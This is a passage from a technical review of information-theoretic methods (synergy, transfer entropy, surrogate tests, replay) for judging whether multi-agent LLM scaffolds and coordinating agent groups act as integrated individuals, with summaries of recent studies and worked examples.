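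The practical criterion was weakest in the ToM condition for GPT-4.1 but strongest there for Gemini and Qwen3. Personas alone gave the highest success rate for three of the four models. Most groups contained agents with distinct habits even in the plain condition, where all ten had the same prompt (last column). Each agent sees only its own past guesses, so a chance difference in the first round can persist without any agent adjusting to another. The small Llama model had differentiated agents in at least 80% of its groups but still failed nearly every game.

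Qwen3, which Riedl describes as a reasoning model, often got stuck before guessing. One agent learned that 8 was too low and 9 too high, concluded that no whole number could be right, and reread the instructions, without considering that the others' guesses had changed. Other agents went back and forth between taking the midpoint and adjusting to the group. Some recognised that the group was oscillating but still could not settle on a number. Riedl calls this "paralysis under coordination ambiguity". To fix it, Riedl added a line telling agents to repeat their last guess if they caught themselves reconsidering it more than once. That line changes how the game is played, so the Qwen3 results are not strictly comparable with the rest.

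### Does any measure justify "one collective"?

A high I₃ is neither necessary nor sufficient for a group to coordinate well, even though I₃ rose sharply in the ToM condition and concerns what the group does next. I₃ covers only the next round, and a group that alternates between too high and too low is very predictable one round ahead. Among the small Llama model's groups, 15.8% had a significant I₃, compared with 2% for GPT-4.1, and Riedl attributes this to oscillation. Qwen3's combined p-value for I₃ was 1, yet up to 71% of its groups succeeded.

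Informational closure does not distinguish the conditions either. No new information enters from outside after the game draws its target, so every group of ten is closed whether or not its members work together. The agents in a group are connected only by the feedback, and they choose independently given that feedback and their own histories. Any integration must therefore pass through the feedback, which carries about one bit per round.

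Riedl concludes that the ToM groups operate as an integrated, goal-directed unit, while acknowledging that no single measure establishes this. That conclusion seems too strong for the GPT-4.1 results. The ToM prompt made agents more distinct and the group's error easier to predict from its members, but it did not increase synergy on either of the main tests or help the groups win.

### The same game in other studies

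No independent team appears to have repeated the synergy tests, but two have studied the same game. *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj, 2026) compared models from DeepSeek, Google and Meta with earlier data from people, in groups of 2 to 17. In some games the feedback included the size of the error.

People used that extra information well, but the models mostly did not. If a group corrects its error exactly, the slope relating its reaction to the error is −1. Human groups averaged −0.77, a slight undercorrection, while the models averaged −1.39, so they tended to overshoot. No language-model agent ever kept the same guess for an entire numerical-feedback game, whereas 19% of players in large human groups did, which left fewer people to coordinate.

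Maini and colleagues found that copies of one model behaved very similarly and sometimes guessed the same number. This need not contradict the differentiation in the table above, because a statistical test can detect a consistent difference too small to amount to a role. Mixing different models made the groups more varied but no more successful. Instructions to develop consistent roles did not reliably help either, though this test covered only groups of two or three.

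Training had a clearer effect. Maini and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward a Qwen model for keeping its guess when it gave a coherent reason. During training, the probability that the model kept its guess rose from near 0% to near 100%. Groups often did best when this probability was intermediate, which makes sense because a group whose members never change their guesses cannot correct its error.

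In *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, Ilami and Heydari (2026) instead changed what agents could see. Ten identical Qwen2.5-7B agents played six games, including this one, and a manager decided whose past moves each agent could observe. In all six games, an agent's next move depended on the moves it had observed. Agents imitated their peers in five games and avoided their peers' choices in the sixth, where the aim was to spread out.

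Stronger coupling helped in one game and hurt in another. In the guessing game, the group's total came closer to the target when agents observed more of each other. In a game where agents could contribute to a common pool or keep their money, groups did best when agents saw nothing of each other, because observation mainly spread low contributions. The guessing-game result depends on the scoring. Ten identical guesses always add up to a multiple of ten, so agents who all guess the same number can get within 5 of any target. Ilami and Heydari rewarded closeness, so agents could do well by imitating each other. Riedl counted only exact hits, which usually require agents to make different guesses.

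The models named in these studies date from 2024 and 2025. Llama-3.1-8B and the larger models differ enough that the results may not hold for systems released in 2026.

### Convergence and entropy in discussions

Agents that can talk to each other often become more alike. *Tracing Coordination Dynamics in Multi-Turn LLM Discussions* reports 7,500 simulated discussions in which agents had to agree on how to label pieces of text. Over the rounds, the agents' messages became more similar in wording and meaning. Some agents also became more influential than others, although all of them started with identical instructions and no assigned roles.

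In *When Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Help?*, Zhao, Chen and Su (2026) looked instead at entropy, the model's uncertainty about each next token. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team: a debate, a sequence, a team with an orchestrator, and a hybrid in which workers also saw each other's output. Across five small open models and six benchmarks, the single agent was the most accurate in 13 of 30 cases.

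Zhao and colleagues trained a classifier on 245 features, most of them based on entropy, to predict whether a team would answer correctly. For the Qwen models, it predicted failure when agents differed widely in their uncertainty, especially in the first of the two rounds. Single agents could still answer correctly with similarly uneven entropy. For the Llama models, long and uncertain final answers were the main predictor of failure, and higher entropy in the second round was associated with success.

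The pattern also changed with difficulty. On easy arithmetic problems, low entropy in the first round predicted a correct answer. On harder MATH500 problems, teams did better when their agents had somewhat higher entropy on average, as long as total first-round entropy was not extreme. Token entropy measures how unsure the agents are, and two teams with the same entropy could differ completely in how much their members depend on one another.

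## When do a shared model or a short record look like integration?

Agents can score high on most of the measures described so far without affecting one another. In a scaffold, this usually happens because the agents receive the same input, or because the record is too short or changes too much to give reliable probabilities.

### Two subagents that repeat the same bit

Suppose an orchestrator tosses a coin each round and sends the result to two subagents. The first repeats the result one round later, and the second repeats it two rounds later. Neither sees the other's output.

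| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| First subagent | – | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Second subagent | – | – | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The second subagent's next output always equals the first one's current output, and the second's own last output doesn't help predict it. The transfer entropy from the first subagent to the second is therefore 1 bit, the highest possible value, and in the other direction it is 0. A one-way link from the first to the second would produce the same scores.

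Conditioning on the bit the orchestrator sent in the previous round reduces the score to 0, because the second subagent is about to repeat that bit. Conditioning only on the orchestrator's current bit leaves the score at 1. The conditioning therefore has to include enough of the common cause's history to cover the longest delay in the system.

Even when we condition on the right bit, a score of 0 does not show that the link is absent. Suppose we rewire the scaffold so that the second subagent copies the first instead of taking input from the orchestrator. The first subagent now completely controls the second, but the trace and the conditional score stay the same, so no calculation on this trace can distinguish the two designs.

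The problem is harder when one signal is both a common input and a channel between agents. Papadopoulos and Psannis study a game with such a signal in *Non-Stationarity Breaks Permutation Surrogates in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. In each round, every agent either contributes to a common pool or keeps its money, then sees only how many agents contributed. In one run, the transfer entropy between two learning agents was 0.105 bits in one direction and 0.095 in the other. Neither agent saw the other's choice, but each choice changed the count that the other saw. Conditioning on the count would remove this real influence along with the effect of the shared input. The "too high" or "too low" feedback in Riedl's guessing game is also both a shared input and a channel for all ten agents.

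### What shared weights add

Running two agents on the same model does not in itself create mutual information. Suppose two copies of a model review the same file many times, and each copy independently approves it 90% of the time. They agree in 82% of the reviews, but the mutual information between their verdicts is 0, because one verdict doesn't help predict the other.

Now suppose the files vary, and the model always approves half of them and always rejects the rest. Over many files, the two verdicts share 1 bit of information, although the reviewers never communicate. If the second reviewer ran on a different model that disagreed about one file in ten, the verdicts would share only 0.53 bits. Shared weights therefore increase redundancy by making agents react to a common input in the same way.

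Conditioning on the file would remove the shared bit. But a real scaffold may review each file only once, and one pair of verdicts is not enough to estimate how the verdicts vary for that file. A researcher would have to run the reviewers several times on each file.

### Setting a message instead of recording it

An experiment can distinguish the two designs that produced the same trace. If we replace the first subagent's output with the result of a fresh coin toss, the second subagent's next output will match the toss if it copies the first subagent, and will be unrelated to it if it follows the orchestrator.

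Ay and Polani (2008) turned this idea into a measure, interventional information flow. Doubrovinski (2026), in *Individuality from information and intervention*, describes the version for a system without randomness, in which the researcher holds everything else fixed. The researcher replaces a message with each possible alternative equally often and records the response. The flow is the mutual information between the replacement, δ, and the response, V:

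flow = I(δ;V)

Suppose a reviewer can send one of four reports: no problem, minor, major or critical. A second agent writes a test unless the report is "no problem". If we replace the report with one drawn at random, with all four equally likely, the second agent writes a test three times in four. The information flow is therefore the entropy of a coin with probability ¾, or 0.81 bits. The replacement report contains 2 bits, but the second agent responds the same way to all three kinds of problem.

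The flow can differ greatly from transfer entropy. If the code was clean throughout the recorded run, the reviewer always reported "no problem", so the transfer entropy is 0, but the flow is still 0.81. The flow also covers messages that the agents did not send in that run, including some they might never send in practice.

The flow also depends on how the researcher treats the rest of the system. For a "keep or reverse" order, the flow is 1 bit if the researcher fixes the subagent's current verdict, and 0 bits if that verdict varies at random and nobody records it.

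A language model may also give different replies to the same prompt, so the researcher has to repeat each replacement several times and compare the results with repeated runs that keep the original message. Batra and colleagues' control condition, in which agents reconsidered their answers without seeing their peers, served a similar purpose.

### Exact copies

Exact copies are the extreme case of shared content. Doubrovinski measures content by algorithmic information, the length of the shortest program that can produce one text from another. If two texts are identical, a very short program is enough, however long the texts are. The same is true of one text at two successive moments. Similarity of content alone therefore cannot distinguish one individual at two times from two individuals.

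Doubrovinski tests for integration by changing one region of the system and seeing whether the change reaches another. A region "transmits" to a later region if, for at least three quarters of all possible changes to the first, the change can be recovered from the later region with at most k additional bits. A program of at most k bits must also be able to find the later region, so that a researcher can't collect scattered pieces of information and call them a descendant. Two regions are "separated" if, for at least three quarters of the changes, the later region carries at most k bits about the change. An individual is a group of histories between which changes can pass.

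Two cellular automata (grids of cells that update by a fixed rule) show why experiments are necessary. Each cell holds two bits. The first rule changes nothing, while the second rule keeps each cell's first bit and passes its second bit to the cell on its right. If all the second bits start at 0, neither system ever changes. Suppose the first bits contain two copies of a pattern, some distance apart. No change to one copy can reach the other under the first rule, but under the second rule, a change to one copy's second bits travels to the other and arrives intact.

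The equivalent would be two scaffolds, each with two subagents that have identical contexts and share a notes file that stays empty. The second subagent reads the file at every step in one scaffold and never reads it in the other. If the trace records only what the subagents write, the two scaffolds look the same until someone adds a note to the file.

Recording which changes have an effect is not enough either. Doubrovinski compares a rule that moves a pattern along intact with one that reduces each cell to a single bit indicating whether the cell contains an odd or even number of 1s. For suitable starting patterns, the two runs are identical, and exactly the same changes have an effect. But with eight bits per cell, the second rule loses seven of every eight bits of a random change. A subagent that forwards a full report and one that forwards only "pass" or "fail" differ in the same way,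 so researchers need to measure how much information arrives.

In another of Doubrovinski's examples, a cell becomes 1 if an odd number of its four neighbours are 1. A pattern in a square with sides of q cells splits into four individuals by step q. At later steps that are powers of two, each is an exact copy of the original. The copies are identical because they share an origin, but they count as four individuals because a change to one no longer reaches the others. Forked subagents similarly start with copies of the orchestrator's conversation. By this standard, a fork becomes separate when changes to its context stop reaching the orchestrator. A short final report might not reconnect them, because it would carry only a small part of those changes.

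The formal results cover only deterministic systems, so the comparison with scaffolds is an analogy. The paper is a recent preprint, and Doubrovinski says that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 formulated the definitions, proved the results and wrote the text. However, readers can check the example with two bits per cell by hand, and it is enough to show that identical traces can come from systems with different individuals.

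### How a short record inflates the score

A common input creates a real statistical dependence that is easy to mistake for integration, and a short record can even show a dependence that does not exist. Suppose two agents toss separate fair coins and the record covers only two rounds. The probability that both outputs change between rounds is ¼, and when this happens, each output perfectly predicts the other in the record. The estimated mutual information is 1 bit in that case and 0 otherwise, so it averages 0.25 bits although the true value is 0.

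This is the plug-in estimate, which treats observed frequencies as if they were the true probabilities. It can never be negative, so when the true value is 0 every error is upward. For two independent variables with a and b possible states and N observations, the average error is approximately

bias ≈ (a − 1)(b − 1) / (2N ln 2) bits

The formula follows because the plug-in method underestimates entropy by about (m − 1)/(2N ln 2) bits for a variable with m states and N observations. Mutual information is H(X) + H(Y) − H(X,Y). If X and Y have four states each, their separate entropies are each underestimated by 3 units of 1/(2N ln 2) bits, and their joint entropy, which has 16 states, by 15. Because the joint entropy is subtracted, mutual information is overestimated by 15 − 6 = 9 units, or about 0.32 bits for 20 observations and 0.03 bits for 200.

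Riedl's test for pairs of agents uses variables of this size. Each agent has two possible values, so a pair has four possible joint states in the current round and four in the next. A game of 21 rounds provides 20 observations. If both agents guessed at random, the estimated mutual information between their current and next joint states would still be about a third of a bit before correction.

Transfer entropy has a similar bias, multiplied by the number of possible histories of the target. For one-bit agents and 200 observations, the bias is about 0.007 bits if the calculation includes only the target's last state and about 0.06 bits if it includes the last four.

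### Bias correction and binning

The Miller–Madow correction adds the missing (m − 1)/(2N ln 2) back to each entropy, where m is the number of states that occur in the record. It works less well for very short records. With 16 equally likely joint states and 20 observations, only about 11.6 states occur on average, so the correction removes about 0.17 of the expected 0.32 bits.

Riedl's main analysis uses a different correction, the Jeffreys prior, which adds half an observation to every possible state. With 16 states and 20 observations, a state that never occurred gets an estimated probability of 0.5/28, or about 2%, instead of 0. In the main analysis, about 32% of the GPT-4.1 groups had significant emergence capacity. The share fell to 20% with the Miller–Madow correction and the alternative definition of redundancy, MMI.

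Very small values are not meaningful, even after correction. Some of Papadopoulos and Psannis's mutual information estimates were slightly negative, down to −0.00014 bits, entirely because of the correction. When they checked five transfer entropies with an independent program, two results differed from their own by up to 0.0003 bits. That difference is larger than the average score of their unconnected pairs, so researchers should not compare values this small across programs.

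Binning reduces the bias by merging states before the calculation, as when Riedl sorts guesses into "high" and "low". With three bins instead of two, a pair of agents has nine joint states, and the bias at 200 observations rises from 0.03 to 0.23 bits.

Coarse bins can also hide a real link. Suppose one agent picks a number from 1 to 8 at random, and another reports whether it is odd or even. The number and the report share 1 bit of information. If the researcher records only whether the number is above 4, that record shares no information with the report, because each half of the range contains two odd and two even numbers. Riedl warns of the opposite error, in which a threshold blurs differences between agents and makes synergy look larger than it is.

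### What a shuffle destroys

A surrogate test handles bias differently. The researcher shuffles the record to destroy the dependence being tested, recalculates the score, and repeats this perhaps 200 times. Scores from shuffled records of the same length have about the same bias as the real score, so a real score well above nearly all of them needs an explanation other than bias. The possible explanations depend on what the shuffle destroyed.

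| Shuffle | Keeps | Destroys |
|---|---|---|
| Reorder one agent's outputs at random | How often the agent gives each output | Its memory and its timing relative to others |
| Shift one agent's record in time | The agent's own patterns | Its timing relative to others |
| Swap outputs among agents within each round | The group's total in each round | Which agent did what |
| Move blocks of rounds for all agents together | Patterns within a block | Longer patterns, including each agent's own |

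Swapping agents' outputs within each round tests for roles. If one agent always guesses high and another always low, the swap removes this difference but keeps the group's totals the same. Shifting one agent's record in time tests whether agents respond to each other at particular moments.

The last shuffle in the table, which moves rounds in blocks of two, can make unrelated agents look coordinated. Suppose two agents never interact, and each repeats its last output nine times in ten. Under MMI, they have 0.53 bits of synergy, as do any two unrelated agents with that much memory. Shifting one record in time leaves this at 0.53, so the corrected score is correctly 0. The block shuffle breaks about half of the transitions from one round to the next, and the synergy in the shuffled record falls to about 0.14. The corrected score is then about 0.39 bits, all of which comes from each agent's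 own memory.

Riedl's main text describes shifting records in time, but the appendix describes moving blocks of rounds jointly for all agents. If the reported guessing-game scores depend on the second procedure, some of the apparent synergy could be individual persistence. Riedl also removed linear trends from the guesses, but that would not remove this persistence.

### When behaviour changes over time

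Surrogate tests can also fail because the agents' behaviour changes during the record, which statisticians call non-stationarity. Suppose a reviewer and a test runner work independently. In the first half of a run, each reports a problem in half of the rounds, and in the second half neither reports any. Their reports share no information within each half, but they share 0.07 bits over the whole run because time acts as a common cause: both agents report problems only in the first half. The transfer entropy is also about 0.07 bits, so conditioning on the target's last state hardly helps. Shuffling one agent's reports spreads them over the whole run and removes the dependence, so the real score is clearly higher than the shuffled ones.

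Papadopoulos and Psannis measured how often this leads to a wrong conclusion. Their agents learned to play games through reinforcement learning, which works by trial and error. The share of random actions fell from 100% to 2% over about the first 7,800 of 12,000 rounds. The researchers then paired agents from separate runs, which could not have influenced each other. A sound test at the usual threshold should flag about 5% of such pairs.

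On the full record, the test flagged all 2,000 pairs from the game with the common pool and 1,999 of 2,000 from a second game, a race in which the payoff depends on how many agents arrive together. In the first game, the test flagged 99.5% of the pairs using only the first 4,000 rounds but 3.05% using only the last 4,000, so the length of the record was not the reason.

False positives did not require learning either. Random sequences of 0s and 1s, generated without any agents, produced false positives in every pair when the probability of a 1 fell over time. With a constant probability and the same overall share of 1s, the false-positive rate was 5.8%. Giving each learning agent its own schedule did not help, and the test failed even for artificial sequences that drifted in opposite directions.

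The false scores were small, with a median of 0.012 bits, but a cutoff high enough to reject every false link would also have rejected 21.7% of the real ones.

### Remedies and their limits

Shifting one agent's record in time, with the end wrapped around to the beginning, did not solve the problem. The shift pairs late rounds of one agent with early rounds of the other, which destroys the common drift just as reordering does. Papadopoulos and Psannis had more success with three other methods: dropping the first 8,000 rounds, keeping all the rounds but reordering the source only within 32 blocks of 375 rounds, and combining that reordering with conditioning on the block. The table shows the percentage of unconnected pairs that each method flagged.

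| Method | Common pool, one learner | Common pool, four learners | Race, four learners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reorder the full record | 100 | not reported | 99.95 |
| Shift the full record | 100 | not reported | 98.2 |
| Drop the early rounds | 3.05 | 8.20 | 11.80 |
| Reorder within blocks | 5.25 | 9.80 | 5.50 |
| Condition on the block | 5.05 | 20.25 | 8.55 |

Papadopoulos and Psannis recommend reordering within blocks, because it preserves the slow drift in the shuffled copies and was the only remedy to reach about 5% in both original games. Anything from 16 to 256 blocks worked about equally well. But none of the remedies was good enough with four learners in the common-pool game. The test still flagged every pair after conditioning on the records of one or two other agents from separate runs.

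Reordering within blocks works only if behaviour is nearly constant inside each block. When Papadopoulos and Psannis made artificial sequences drift faster, the false-positive rate rose to 31.75%. The method can also miss real influence that changes slowly. They tested this with an agent that ignored everything it observed and contributed less often over time. Its choices affected the count that the learners saw, so influence could run only from the agent to the learners. Reordering within blocks detected this influence in 43% of pairs, compared with 57.5% for dropping the early rounds.

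In a sensitivity test, one agent copied another in a small share of rounds. When it copied in 4% of rounds, reordering within blocks detected 82.5% of the links, conditioning detected 58%, and dropping the early rounds detected 48.5%. At 2%, all three methods missed more than half of the links, even though the runs were 12,000 rounds long. A negative result from these tests is therefore weak evidence that two agents are independent.

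### From learning agents to language models

Papadopoulos and Psannis did not test language models, whose weights normally stay fixed while a scaffold runs. The failure probably occurs with language models too, since the artificial sequences show that it requires only two records whose probabilities change over time. Agents in a coding scaffold that move together from planning to coding to testing would meet that condition. The agents in Riedl's game, whose prompts all advise binary search, might also meet it. Their guesses change quickly at first and slowly later, and subtracting a linear trend removes only part of this pattern. Riedl's comparison with simulated agents that only perform binary search should account for it better.

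The remedies may not work. A subagent with 60 recorded steps cannot provide 16 useful blocks, since each would contain fewer than four steps. Dropping the early steps could remove most of the task, and the later steps might be no more stable. Language models also have no known schedule of random actions to show where the change in behaviour ends.

Another method avoids combining data from different times. Papadopoulos and Psannis repeated the games and estimated transfer entropy across runs at the same round. They made the shuffled copies by exchanging the source's record between runs, so each record kept its own drift. This flagged one of 30 unconnected pairs in the common-pool game and two of 30 in the race, too few tests to say whether the method is better than the other remedies. Each test also required 50 runs in the first game and 30 in the second. The method suits scaffolds in that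 a developer can run the same task many times, but the runs may not stay aligned. By the twentieth step, one run might be testing while another is still reading files, and combining them would again mix different phases of the work.

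## How would one measure an orchestrator with its subagents?

No published study appears to have measured transfer entropy or PID between an orchestrator and its subagents. The groups Riedl studied had no orchestrator, and Goodall and colleagues analysed dialogues and essays. This procedure therefore combines steps from several kinds of research, and its worked examples are invented.

### What the architecture settles in advance

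Unlike a biologist studying an organism, a developer can learn much about which parts of the system can affect each other by reading the scaffold's code. *MS-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for delegation, describes the usual arrangement, in which the orchestrator starts a group of isolated subagents, called a wave, at the same time.

If the subagents share no files either, two subagents in the same wave cannot affect each other at all. Between waves, they can do so only through the orchestrator, and this limits how strong the influence can be. For a fixed task, let R be what the code reviewer has in its context, M its report, P the orchestrator's next prompt to the test runner, and T the test runner's response. Each depends only on the one before it, so

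I(R;T) ≤ I(M;P) ≤ H(M)

This is the data-processing inequality, which means that no later step can restore information that an earlier step has lost. If the report is only "pass" or "fail", the reviewer can influence the test runner by at most 1 bit, however many files it has read. If the orchestrator's next prompt does not depend on the report, the limit is 0.

A shared environment removes this limit. In Kim and colleagues' formal description, an orchestrated system has message links only between the orchestrator and each subagent, but all the agents act in one environment. A test runner that writes a log file can influence any subagent that later reads it, and a diagram of the messages would not show this influence.

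It also matters what each agent reads. Ren, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Rule-Based Workflows*, describe a system in which every message must have the orchestrator as its sender or recipient. However, their formula for a subagent's reply includes the history of messages between the orchestrator and the other agents. If subagents really receive this history, one subagent's report reaches another even when the orchestrator does not forward it. ("Information flow" in the paper's subtitle refers to the way the system coordinates its agents, and the experiments measure accuracy and cost.)

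### Parts that exist for one call

The next step is to choose the parts, and subagents make this awkward because many of them last for only one call. *MyAG* (2026), a framework for building agent systems, can run a subsystem in two modes. In stateless mode, the scaffold resets the subsystem before each call, which makes it behave much like a tool. In stateful mode, the subsystem keeps its memory between calls.

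A stateless subagent has no earlier calls from which to predict its next one, so the researcher has to measure the role across repeated runs. The researcher treats every code reviewer that starts with the same standing instructions as an example of one role, and estimates the probabilities from all of them together. This can fail in the system Ruan and colleagues describe, where the orchestrator equips each subagent for its particular job and no two may be alike. The researcher could then group subagents by type of task, though this would mix some that behave differently.

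The choice of time step can change the answer completely. Roman and Roman implement subagents as a special type of tool that reasons over several steps and explores files by trial and error. If we record one observation per call, such a subagent has no memory from one observation to the next and looks like any other tool. If we record every step within a call, its earlier findings help predict what it does next. Both descriptions are correct, so a researcher should report results for at least two time steps.

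For each part, the researcher then needs a variable with few enough values to count, such as the reviewer's verdict, the type of order it received, or whether any test failed. Semantic transfer entropy could replace the counting when the wording matters.

In a scaffold, the macro signal can produce a positive score even when the subagents contribute nothing. Suppose the signal is whether the orchestrator's task list contains an open problem, and the list never changes during a run. The signal then predicts itself perfectly, and the subagents provide no information about it. If half of the runs have an open problem, the practical criterion is 1 − 0 = 1 bit. Riedl and Rosas warn about this case, in which the amount subtracted is close to 0 and a positive score reflects only the macro signal. Including the orchestrator as one of the parts corrects the error here, because its stored list then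 accounts for the whole bit and the score falls to 0.

Two subagents in the same wave that share no environment also provide a useful null case. They cannot affect each other, so any transfer entropy measured between them must come from a common cause or from estimation error. If a program finds a strong link between such a pair, its results for other pairs are unlikely to be correct. Researchers still need the shuffled records described in the previous section, since pairs that can interact may behave differently.

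It makes sense to test the program on cases with known answers before using it on a trace. Riedl and Rosas suggest copies, XOR, AND, and a target that contains two independent bits. The last case distinguishes MMI from BROJA. They consider an exact decomposition practical for up to about five parts, which is enough for many scaffolds, although there may still be too few runs.

### A reviewer that seems to remember

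After making these choices, the researcher can calculate each part's self-prediction and how much the other parts influence that part. Suppose a scaffold reviews a program over several waves. In a random half of the waves, the orchestrator asks the code reviewer to review the same code again, and the reviewer repeats its last verdict nine times in ten. In the other half, the orchestrator gives it new code, and the new verdict is as unpredictable as a fair coin toss.

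Overall, the reviewer repeats its verdict 70% of the time. If h(q) is again the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability q, the self-prediction is 1 − h(0.7) = 0.12 bits. Knowing the type of order reduces the remaining uncertainty from 0.88 to 0.73 bits, so the transfer entropy from the orchestrator is 0.15 bits. The reviewer's past and the orchestrator's order both help to predict the next verdict, as one would expect of a semi-autonomous subagent.

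Now suppose the reviewer is stateless. It can repeat its last verdict only because the orchestrator copies that verdict into the prompt whenever it asks for a second look. The researcher can detect this in the trace by recording the copied verdict along with the type of order. The reviewer's last verdict then adds no information beyond the orchestrator's message, so the autonomy measure A falls from 0.27 bits to 0. The self-prediction stays at 0.12 bits even though the orchestrator holds the memory.

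The researcher can confirm this with an experiment that sets the copied verdict to "safe" in half of the trials and "unsafe" in the other half, at a wave where the orchestrator asks for a second look. The reviewer follows the copied verdict in 90% of trials, so the information flow is 1 − h(0.1) = 0.53 bits. If the reviewer had relied on its own notes instead, changing the copied verdict would have had little effect, and erasing the notes would have had a large one.

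### Replaying a run from a saved state

A developer can often return a scaffold to an earlier state and let it continue differently, which nobody can do with a brain or an ant colony. This is possible because a scaffold's state consists of text, files and program variables. Replay also starts every copy from the same moment, so the runs don't diverge before the comparison begins.

*ReplayRCA* (2026) describes one such method for finding which action caused an agent to fail. The program repeats the recorded actions up to the chosen step and checks that every observation matches the recorded one byte for byte. It then runs the agent to the end five times after a replacement action and five times after the original action. The runs from the original action are a placebo, showing how much the results vary when the researcher has changed nothing.

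Results can vary even at temperature 0. Yu (2026), in *AdaptOrch*, attributes this to how providers group requests on their servers, rounding differences in distributed computation, and parallel agents finishing in a different order. *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* (2026) describes a control used in a game where agents have to identify hidden opponents. The researchers saved 30 games at the start of each day and replayed the days with one speaker's language altered. For each speaker and day, they also ran two replays without the alteration. Model responses before the first altered speech came from a shared cache, so the altered and unaltered replays had exactly the same history up to that point.

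Another way to reduce the noise is to reuse the random numbers used in sampling. A model usually draws each token at random from its probabilities, and *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (2026) describes how to save the random numbers from these draws and apply them again after changing the prompt, so that the chance variation is the same in both versions. This requires control over the sampling, which developers using a provider's hosted model usually don't have.

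Researchers can change more than the wording of a message. *Knowledge-Based Zero-Replay Debugging of Multi-Agent LLM Traces* (2026) lists messages, routes, memory writes, tool calls and whole agents as possible targets. To measure individuality, researchers can erase a subagent's memory to test how much the subagent depends on its own past, or change the orchestrator's message to test how much the subagent depends on the orchestrator. Deleting a single item can also be informative. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) removed one of ten documents from an agent's search results and replayed the run from there, repeating this for every document at every search step.

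What is measured also depends on where the replacement comes from. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) presents a program that lets the same model choose again at the same step, so the alternatives are ones the agent could plausibly have produced. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026), a survey, describes a method for teams that likewise keeps the history fixed and samples other messages from one agent. Sampling from the agent measures the influence of its usual variation, whereas giving every possible message equal weight is closer to measuring how much influence the agent could have.

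Most of this work records whether the task succeeded, because its purpose is to explain failures. A researcher interested in individuality should instead record what the other parts do next. A changed report might send the test runner to a different folder without changing the final answer. The measured effect on success would then be 0, even though the report influenced the test runner.

Replay takes a lot of computation. Comparing two versions of one message with five continuations each takes ten continuations, so testing one message at each of 20 steps takes 200. The estimate for a single message is still rough. If the message has no effect and the response is a fair coin toss, ten continuations give an average of 0.09 bits of apparent flow. *Knowledge-Based Zero-Replay Debugging* offers a partial solution, a small model that learns from earlier replays to predict which events are most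 worth testing. The model makes its predictions in milliseconds, but they only rank events and cannot replace replay itself.

Some scaffolds cannot be restored. *ReplayRCA* assumes a deterministic environment whose whole state the program can rebuild, but an agent cannot take back an email it has sent. Recorded web pages help only until the altered run requests a page that the original run never opened.

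### Two random bits and an orchestrator

Joint information is the easiest measurement to misread. Suppose two subagents each return an independent random verdict in every wave, and the orchestrator reports a conflict if the verdicts differ. The orchestrator's output is the XOR of the two verdicts, so the verdicts carry 1 bit of synergy about the output under both MMI and BROJA.

But the subagents never interact. Each would return the same verdicts if the other did not exist. The synergy comes entirely from the rule the orchestrator uses to combine their reports.

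A small change to the scaffold produces real interdependence without changing the synergy. The subagents start each run with random bits. After every wave, the orchestrator sends the XOR of their two reports to the first subagent and the first subagent's old report to the second. Each subagent returns the bit it receives as its next report. Across many runs, the two reports in any wave are still independent fair bits, and the orchestrator still outputs their XOR.

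| Measurement (bits) | New random bits | Bits fed back |
|---|---|---|
| Synergy about the orchestrator's next output | 1 | 1 |
| Self-prediction of each subagent | 0 | 0 |
| Transfer entropy between subagents, each way | 0 | 1 |
| Joint self-prediction of the two subagents | 0 | 2 |

The first two rows do not distinguish the systems. The lower rows show that only the second pair carries information from one wave to the next, and that it does so jointly. If we add the orchestrator and divide the joint self-prediction by the entropy, as Bourrat suggests, the whole scaffold scores ⅓ with new random bits and 1 with feedback after the first wave.

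Replay gives the same answer. If a researcher reverses one subagent's report, the orchestrator's output changes in both systems. The effect stops there in the system with new random bits, but reaches both subagents within two waves in the system with feedback. All of it passes through the orchestrator, so conditioning on the orchestrator's messages would reduce the transfer entropy between the subagents to 0. The conditional score helps rule out a direct channel, but the unconditional score and the replay show that the subagents depend on each other.

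Synergy about a scaffold's output does not show that the scaffold is an integrated collective. Synergy about the subagents' own future states is better evidence, but only if it exceeds the score for unrelated agents with similar memories.

### Expected profiles

The measurements are therefore most useful together. The table shows the expected pattern for a tool-like subagent, a semi-autonomous one and an interdependent team. These predictions come from the constructed examples and have not yet been tested on real scaffolds.

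| Measurement | Tool-like subagent | Semi-autonomous subagent | Interdependent team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-prediction beyond the orchestrator's message | Near 0 | Clearly above 0 | Low for each member if information keeps moving between them |
| Influence of the orchestrator's message | Almost all that is predictable | Part of what is predictable | High, including information from other members |
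| Joint self-prediction beyond the members' own | Near 0 | Near 0 if subagents work separately | High |
| Replay with a different message | The next output follows the message | The next output changes some of the time | The change spreads to other members |
| Replay with the subagent's memory erased | Little or no change | The subagent behaves differently | Other members also behave differently |

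The subagent that obeys half of its orders has the second profile, and so does a subagent that searches for information over many steps, if the time step is short enough. A stateless subagent has the first profile from call to call, though its self-prediction can still look high if the researcher leaves the prompt out of the calculation.

A scaffold can fit more than one column. Its subagents might be semi-autonomous within each wave but interdependent over a whole task, because their separate findings determine what the orchestrator asks next. An orchestrator with tool-like subagents can also behave as a single individual, with nearly all of the memory in one place. The "interdependent team" column also describes a single individual, but one whose memory is spread across the members.

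Redundant teams, such as debaters who converge on one answer, do not fit the table well, because erasing one member's memory may change nothing if the others restore its opinion in the next round.

If the results change with the time step or the choice of variables, the researcher should report the range, not just the clearest profile. Riedl and Rosas recommend dividing scores by the target's entropy or by the total information before comparing conditions, because otherwise a subagent with more varied output can appear more synergistic. They also ask researchers to report which questions the researchers could not answer.

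### How certain is the orchestrator about whom to call?

Recent work on orchestrators provides part of what such a measurement needs. In *Recognize Your Orchestrator*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied an orchestrator that chooses one of seven subagents at each step. They built 679 tasks by working backwards from known answers to the tool outputs that would lead to them, then had different models act as the orchestrator.

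At every step, they calculated the entropy of the probabilities that the orchestrator assigned to the seven subagents. It is 0 if the orchestrator is certain about which subagent to call and log₂ 7 = 2.81 bits if all seven are equally likely. They then fitted a curve to the entropy over time:

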